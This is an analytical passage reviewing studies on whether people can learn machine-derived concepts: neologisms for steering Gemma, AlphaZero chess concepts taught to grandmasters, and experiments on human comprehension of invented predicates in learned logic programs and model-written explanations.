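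| Concept | Trained word | Description | Best synonym | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% | – |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% | – |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 71% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% | 13% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% | 30% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% | 67% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% | 49% |

On average the descriptions did almost as well as the words, scoring 83% against 92%. But plug-in evaluation only tests whether a description is enough to produce the effect, so an inaccurate description can pass. The word for wrong answers came from examples with factual errors and similar flaws. Its description instead specifies random words or strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. A random string is certainly a wrong answer, which may be why the description scored higher than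 the word.

The synonyms are even less reliable. Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for the word that made it overuse "like". The researchers had started training from the embedding of "single", so these synonyms probably reflect that starting point rather than what the word meant after training.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among ten suggestions. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because no human reader would expect this effect from its meaning.

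All seven concepts were easy to put into English, since the researchers had generated the training answers with plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." A harder case in the same paper is a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word, but only 28% with five examples in the prompt. Nobody has a short phrase for what these answers have in common, so a reliable description would tell people something new.

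### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach machine concepts to people. AlphaZero is a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The concepts they looked for are latent predicates, each represented by a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. They chose the concepts as follows:

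1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training were likely to matter there.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. Write z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the network's activity at step t of the better and the worse line. They then looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step. (A working version also needs a positive margin, because otherwise v = 0 would do.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.
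3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so of every thousand candidates about 17 survived.

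Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried four new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players never saw a name for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
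|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last result as 7 of 15, but the stated improvement of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 correct solutions to 24 of 52.

One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

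### What four players can show

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. Each concept's change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes must total 11 to average 0.85. Eight gains, two losses and three zeros with that total have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence against chance is much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would make it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

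The study also had no control group of players. In the earlier test with programs, a student trained on a concept's own positions improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Because the grandmasters had no similar comparison, their gains could have come from easier puzzles in the final round or from learning to expect counterintuitive answers. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think experienced players are less susceptible to the second. They call the result a proof of concept, which is more cautious than the statement by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim that the players were "successfully taught".

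Even if the players did learn the concepts, they did so without new words. The study therefore supports the idea that people can learn concepts from a machine, but not that they need neologisms to do it. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. This label is too general to meet the criterion for neologisms, since it would hardly help anyone choose a move.

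### Definition, examples or practice

Suppose somebody calls h "dax" and wants to teach the word. The quickest way is to define it: A is a dax of B if A is B's mother or B is A's father. This definition settles every case and uses only words readers know. But a hasty reader may reverse the second half and conclude that "dax" means "parent".

Contrasting examples can prevent that mistake. Matilda is a dax of her daughter Alice, but Alice is not a dax of Matilda. Alice is a dax of her father Jake, but Jake is not a dax of Alice. The last example rules out "parent". All four also fit a narrower concept, in which the only daxes are mothers of their children and daughters of their fathers. Another example, such as "Sam is a dax of his father Harry", shows that sons count too. A learner can't be sure from examples alone that there are no further exceptions.

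When learners practice with feedback, they judge new pairs and then find out the right answers. If a learner wrongly denies that Sam is a dax of Harry, the teacher can see the specific misunderstanding and choose the next pair to address it. This takes longer and requires a source of correct answers. For a latent predicate, that source may be the classifier itself, in which case learners will also pick up its errors.

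The studies of language models and grandmasters offer only indirect evidence about which way of teaching a new term is best. On the five concepts that allow a comparison, Gemma averaged 87% with a description and 46% with ten contrasting examples. But with the same kind of examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%, so the result depends heavily on the learner. The grandmasters had to rely on examples because there was no adequate description.

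The players also received one round of feedback, because they saw AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles they had already attempted, but they could not find out what was wrong with their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see how AlphaZero responds. Until someone compares the three methods by teaching people the same term with each, it seems sensible to combine them, starting with the definition if there is one, adding examples aimed at the most likely misreadings, and finishing with practice on new cases.

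### Steering a model without grasping the concept

One objection to the experiments with Gemma is that using a word successfully is not the same as understanding it. Anyone can type "Give me a lack answer" and get a shorter reply without knowing why it works or what "lack" would do in a different request. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues write that being able to refer to a concept does not mean that one understands it, but they count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as an instruction that the model follows. They also expect better understanding to improve communication. That is plausible, but the objection is about whether successful communication implies understanding.

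A new word gives people a way to investigate the concept it names. Once people have a word for what Gemma considers a good answer, they can negate it, or ask for answers that are good in this sense but short, and see what happens. One such experiment produced a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe, which suggests that Gemma gives refusals low scores. A user can then predict what will happen with other requests and test the prediction.

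This reply succeeds only if the user makes the prediction before seeing the result. Otherwise the model applies the concept for her. The grandmasters had to find the moves in the final round without AlphaZero's help, so their results, though uncertain, are at least evidence about what people had learned. A person can get a perfect list of every dax in a family tree from a logic program without knowing what the word means. To show that she understands it, she would have to pick out the daxes in a new family herself, which is also how researchers have tested readers of learned logic programs.

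## Testing whether people understand the theory

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their measure of understanding on school comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it.

### Four measures

For a theory P and a population of readers S, they define four quantities:

- The comprehensibility score, C(S,P), is the average accuracy with which people from S classify new, randomly chosen cases after briefly studying P, when they can no longer see it.
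- Inspection time, T(S,P), is the average time they spend studying P before they apply it.
- Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is how often they give the correct public name to a predicate p that they see only under a private name.
- Naming time, N(S,p), is the average time they study the theory before they suggest a name for p.

If six out of ten people who read the rules for inv suggest "parent", for example, its predicate recognition in that group is 0.6.

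All four depend on who the readers are. In a pilot study, 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, all with a strong background in logic programming, answered questions about the family programs, and 13 got every question right. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues observe in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, an earlier paper on the same work, that these students gained nothing from familiar names or from an invented predicate. Anyone who tests a theory only on expert colleagues may likewise find that every version seems equally clear.

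About a third of the students at Imperial made notes on their answer sheets. Some wrote a meaningful name next to each predicate before answering the questions, although nobody had told them to. Muggleton and colleagues took this as a sign that names make the questions easier.

### Four family relations

The main experiment took place in April 2016 with cognitive science students in Osnabrück, who had all taken at least one course on the programming language Prolog. Of the 87 who began, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" more than half the time. The remaining 78 worked through programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, always in that order. Every program used p as the name of its target relation.

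For each relation, the students saw a family tree, the facts and the rules, and then answered seven questions. Five asked whether p holds between two people, such as john and sam. The other two asked who fits, for example which X makes p(X,bob) true. The students also had to give p a meaningful name. The researchers varied three things:

- **The names.** Half the students saw father, mother and ordinary first names. The others saw q1, q2 and two-letter strings.
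- **The invented predicate.** Each student saw two programs with the helper predicate p1, which means "parent", and two without it.
- **The naming task.** Some students had to name the relation before the seven questions and others afterwards.

This 2 × 2 × 2 design has eight combinations, with about ten students in each for any one relation. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of seven, with the number of students in brackets:

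| Relation | Correct name for p | Incorrect name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The gap between students who named a relation correctly and those who misnamed it is statistically significant for all four relations (p < 0.001). It is widest for ancestor, the only recursive relation. On the grandparent questions, someone who guesses at random and never chooses "don't know" has a one in two chance on five questions and a one in four chance on two, and so averages three correct answers. If the ancestor questions had the same form, the students who misnamed that relation did no better than guessing.

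When participants gave a wrong name, it was often too broad, such as "related", but for grandparent it was often too narrow, such as "grandson" or "grandfather". Only 36% named the grandfather relation correctly, perhaps partly because readers cannot tell from the private version which of q1 and q2 is the father. "Grandmother" fits those rules just as well, and the published account leaves out how the two raters marked it.

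### What the family experiment supports

The table shows that people who recognise a relation also tend to apply it correctly, but recognising it may not be what helps them. A student who is good at logic will probably do both. Those who named the relation last had already answered seven questions about it, which may have helped them find the name.

The researchers did vary the order of the tasks. They expected students to do better if they had to think of a name first, but found no general gain. This is weak evidence against the value of names, because asking students for a name does not give them one. Depending on the relation, between 31% and 64% of students gave a wrong name or none, and a wrong name could hurt understanding as much as a right one helps it.

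Average scores were higher with the public names for all four relations. The effect was significant for grandfather, at 1.55 questions (p = 0.03), and marginal for great-grandparent, at 1.12 questions (p = 0.069). For grandfather, the effect also depended strongly on whether the program contained p1 (p = 0.017), so the 1.55 figure does not describe both cases well.

This comparison cannot show whether calling the invented predicate "parent" would help people understand the theory, because both versions label it p1. The private version disguises the observed predicates, father and mother, and the people in the tree, so the experiment tested only the effect of familiar names for these. The students who saw p1 also had to name it, but the published scores cover only names for p, so we cannot tell from them how many students recognised the invented predicate.

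The evidence that p1 itself helps is weak. Muggleton and colleagues expected the largest benefit for great-grandparent, where p1 shortens the theory most, from eight rules to three. They found a marginal benefit of about 1.6 questions (p = 0.09), and only among students who had private names and did the naming task last. They point out that these students had the least other help. But there were four combinations of names and naming order. If p1 made no difference, the chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would reach p = 0.09 is 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31%.

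There was also little room for improvement. The 78 students averaged 6.2 out of 7 on great-grandparent, the highest score of the four relations, even though half of the programs for it were the longest in the experiment. They had already practised on two similar relations, so this doesn't prove that length doesn't hurt understanding. The fixed order also makes the low scores for ancestor hard to interpret, because the students reached it last and may have been tired.

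The experiment departed from the definitions in two ways. Readers are supposed to apply a theory "without further sight" of it, but the students saw the rules again with the first question or the naming task. The recorded time also included much more than inspection, because it ran from the moment a problem appeared until the student had answered all seven questions. Longer times went with lower scores, but the correlation was −0.38, so time accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores.

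The time people take to name a predicate may be more useful in practice. Students who gave the right name took less time than those who gave a wrong one, except for ancestor, although the difference was clearly significant only for the grandfather program without p1. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that if a user hesitates over a name, the system could show examples of the predicate, such as the pairs in the family tree for which it holds.

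### Rules about imaginary chemistry

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues ran their second experiment with 43 students who knew Prolog. They tested whether a learned theory teaches people something they could not find in the data themselves. They used their imaginary chemistry example, in which the reactions q1 and q2 stand in for father and mother, and "exothermic" stands in for grandparent.

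One group of 22 saw the observed reactions, five exothermic pairs of substances and five pairs that were not exothermic, and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was right. Another wrote a single rule, q2 followed by q1, which is one of the four needed. The researchers excluded the student who had found the rule and gave the other 21 two tests of seven questions, one before and one after showing them the four rules that Metagol had learned. The second group did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and took one test.

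| Group | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules at once | – | 4.33 |

Practice could explain part of the first group's improvement, but the second group had no earlier test and still scored about 2.6 questions higher after seeing the rules than the first group did without them. That difference is more than three and a half standard errors. The two groups' scores after seeing the rules do not differ significantly (p = 0.119).

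The size of the gain is less certain, because part of it may only reflect students becoming willing to answer. Random guessing on this kind of test gives an average of three, so a score of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know". Both groups still did better than guessing once they had the rules, and Muggleton and colleagues present the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in Michie's sense.

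However, the four rules contain no hidden predicate, since they use only q1 and q2, which also occur in the observations. The experiment shows that people can apply learned rules whose predicates have private names. It leaves open whether they could also have managed with an invented predicate on top of q1 and q2.

### Applying a rule and making sense of it

A student can answer all seven questions about exothermic pairs by tracing arrows from one substance to the next, without knowing what the reactions have in common. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, provide terms for what such a test leaves out. They call a model syntactically interpretable if people can follow and apply it, epistemically interpretable if it also agrees with what they know about the subject, and pragmatically interpretable if it serves their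 purpose. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is easy to apply but doesn't agree with what people know about weather.

They read the comprehensibility score as mainly a syntactic measure and the naming task as partly an epistemic one. This seems right, and it suggests that a test for hidden predicates needs both measures. Someone who applies p1 correctly but can't name it may still be unable to tell whether the theory is plausible. A name alone is not enough either, since a student who writes "grandparent" may have recognised a familiar pattern without checking the rules.

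Fürnkranz and colleagues question the belief that people prefer short rules. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of learned rules from four domains. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two domains. A learner that minimises literals will therefore not necessarily produce rules that people find more plausible. The study does not show that longer theories are easier to use, because participants did not have to apply the rules.

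### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that explanations based on a learned theory can also reduce people's performance. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses to university students, schoolchildren and online participants, but saw no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game. Players take turns occupying territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three that share a resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses but are much harder to see.

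Their learner produced a strategy for the first player, x, with separate rules for positions that x can win in one, two or three moves. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three places needed for a win and the third is free. To win in two moves, x has to reach a position that satisfies an invented predicate, win_2_1, which requires x to have exactly two pairs and the opponent to have none. From there x threatens to win in two ways, and the opponent, who has no threat, can block only one. The rules for winning in three moves use four more invented predicates. In these positions, x first makes a single threat, which the opponent has to block, and then reaches a position with two threats.

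The researchers unfolded these rules, removed repetitions, and turned them into text and pictures about particular positions, so participants did not see the rules themselves. The main analysis compared 29 online participants who saw these explanations during training with 29 who saw only which moves were right. Both groups started at a similar level.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
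| Win in one move | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Better than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The researchers chose these 58 people from 90 because their first scores were neither very high nor very low, so the results may not apply to beginners or strong players. A smaller trial with students was inconclusive because only two of the nine students in the comparison learned without explanations.

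Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. The first concerns how many theories a person would have to search through to learn the strategy. Suppose that there are m rule templates with at most j conditions each, and p predicates to put into them. The number of possible theories with n rules is then at most

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

With four templates, two conditions and two predicates, there are 32ⁿ possible theories of n rules. The researchers estimated that online participants could manage two rules, or 1,024 possible theories, and students four, or about a million. They count the size of the three-move strategy as seven, which gives about 34 billion. They expect a theory beyond the limit to do harm, because people learn only part of it. The second limit is that an explanation doesn't help if applying it takes as much work as solving the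 problem with only basic knowledge of the game's rules. That would explain the result for one move, where people can simply look for the winning territory.

This account fits the results, but the trial does not test it independently, because the researchers estimated the limits of two and four rules from how much of the strategy the same participants could describe afterwards. To test it independently, they would need to estimate the limit in one group and use it to predict another group's scores.

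The written descriptions also show how hard it is to put a strategy into words. Thirty online participants described why they had made certain moves. For wins in two moves, only two of the 37 descriptions from people who had seen explanations were of high quality, compared with one of 33 from the others. For wins in three moves, no descriptions were of high quality. A test based only on these descriptions would have made almost everyone look equally ignorant, including people who chose good moves.

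The harm came from a theory that was too much to absorb at once, even after someone had removed the hidden predicates and translated the rest into English. The participants never saw a label such as win_3_2, so the names of those predicates can't have caused it. Unfolding therefore doesn't guarantee a readable result. Another option is to teach one predicate at a time. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends the cognitive window to courses of lessons, in which each predicate that people have learned becomes background knowledge for the next. A reader who can already recognise a double threat has less to learn about winning in three moves.

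### The cost of a newly defined term

Each hidden predicate in a theory is another definition for the reader to remember, but removing it usually adds repetition to the rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared these two kinds of complexity in controlled experiments. Participants predicted a system's response, checked a suggested response, or decided whether a change in the input would change whether the suggested response was correct. Newly defined concepts, which they call "cognitive chunks", affected performance more than repeated variables did, and the pattern was the same across tasks and subjects.

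This is a reason to distrust a simple count of literals, which gives a new definition no extra weight. For the grandfather relation, where inv saves nothing, the finding favours the two plain rules. It does not settle the case of great-grandparent, where inv replaces 32 literals with eight, because it does not show whether one new term is harder to understand than 24 extra literals. It also does not separate terms that are new to the reader from familiar words such as "parent".

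### Explanations written by language models

The researchers wrote or edited the Island Game's explanations using templates made for that game, and this takes expert work for every new subject. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy* (2025), a team led by Lun Ai that included Muggleton tried to leave most of this work to language models.

The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test splits the suspects evenly. If a fraction p of the gates is on the smaller side of the split, the test provides

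−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For eight suspects, a split into four and four gives 1 bit, and a split into one and seven gives about 0.54. The researchers scored each choice on this scale, adjusted so that the best available test always earned 1.

An ILP system first learned five predicates, each building on earlier ones, that together pick the best test. Two language models for programming then described the rules in English, and a third combined the descriptions into explanations. Three models rated the explanations, and the researchers chose the final versions from the highest-rated quarter. Each person then learned from examples with either feedback, the models' explanations, or short explanations by experts. Afterwards, they chose tests for circuits and for two problems with the same structure: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered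 list.

Among the 144 people in the analysis, how they learned made no significant difference to their results on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Among the 56 who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations led to better results on circuits than examples alone (p = 0.046) or the models' explanations (p = 0.038). The models' explanations were no better than examples alone. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory and averaged fewer than twenty people per condition, so they need repeating.

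The model judges had rated the longer explanations highly. They even preferred the models' explanations to the templates that earlier studies had used to teach people successfully. Muggleton and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the explanations' length and complexity, which the judges did not penalise. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may write better explanations, but a high rating from another model would not show that those explanations teach people better.

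The name of a predicate may be a further reason. One of the five learned predicates is called exclusively_powers, and it holds if everything that one gate sends towards the lightbulb passes through another. In English, "A exclusively powers B" can mean that A powers nothing except B, or that nothing except A powers B. The first reading is close to the definition. But one of the three explanations that people studied, which a model had written from the version with names, uses the second. A reader who follows it would look for gates that get their power only from the test point and treat all others as possibly faulty.

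Suppose that gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and that a gate works only if all its inputs have power. Someone connects a power source just after gate 1, and the bulb lights up. Gate 1 must then be faulty, and gates 2 and 3 are fine. But according to the explanation, all three gates could still be faulty, because none of them gets its power only from the test point. The researchers had checked this explanation and judged it a correct account of the learned strategy, which shows how easily people can miss a wrong reading when the name is plausible.

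The trial does not show how much the name contributed because, as in the family experiment of 2016, nobody gave people the same theory with different names for its hidden predicates. The researchers did compare programs with meaningful and anonymous names, but only as input for the language models, and only models rated the results.

### A test with four versions of the theory

Someone who wants to know whether a hidden predicate helps or hinders the readers of a theory can make that comparison directly. For great-grandparent, the four versions would be:

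| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Removed | Eight rules about fathers and mothers |
| Anonymous | Three rules with p1 |
| Correctly named | The same three rules with parent |
| Plausibly misnamed | The same three rules with ancestor |

The test could then go as follows:

1. Call the target relation p in every version, because the name "great_grandparent" would give the answer away. Change nothing else.
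2. Draw a new family tree with at least six generations and choose about twenty pairs of people. Half should be ordinary cases, most of them real great-grandparents. The other half should be pairs that the wrong name would lead a reader to accept, such as people four or five generations apart. If the misnamed predicate really meant "ancestor", these pairs would satisfy the rule.
3. Assign each reader to one version at random. Nobody should see two versions, because a reader who has met "parent" will recognise p1.
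4. Give everyone the same time to study the theory. Then either take it away, as the definition of the comprehensibility score requires, or leave it in view for everyone.
5. After the last question, ask what the hidden predicate means. Asking earlier could change how people answer.

The ordinary pairs and the misleading pairs need separate scores, because they answer different questions:

| Result | Likely meaning |
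|---|---|
| Correctly named beats anonymous | The name helps, and choosing it is worth the effort |
| Both score equally high | Readers can work out the meaning from the rules, or the questions are too easy |
| Removed does at least as well as correctly named | The predicate isn't helping these readers, so unfold it |
| Misnamed is worse only on the misleading pairs | Readers trust the name more than the definition, so a wrong name is dangerous |
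| Misnamed does as well as correctly named on all pairs | Readers follow the definition, and the name matters little |
| Anonymous beats misnamed | An uncertain name is worse than none |
| All four score low | The difficulty lies elsewhere in the theory, or readers need it in smaller steps |

A fifth group that sees only examples would show whether the theory helps people learn, has no effect, or does harm, as the explanations for three-move wins did.

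The test has to change when the theory uses a latent predicate. No version of the theory leaves the predicate out, and readers need sample cases in place of a definition. The correct answers should come from people who have labelled the cases independently. If the answers come from the classifier, readers will be marked wrong when they correctly disagree with it.

Most of these studies had too few readers to give clear results. In the chemistry experiment, individual scores typically differed from the average by about two questions out of seven. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a one-question difference between two versions requires about 63 readers per version, or about 250 for all four. A team with only five or six readers can't compare averages, but it can look at individual mistakes. For example, if a reader of the misnamed version accepts most pairs who are five generations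 apart and rejects unrelated people, she has probably followed the word "ancestor" and ignored the two-line definition below it.
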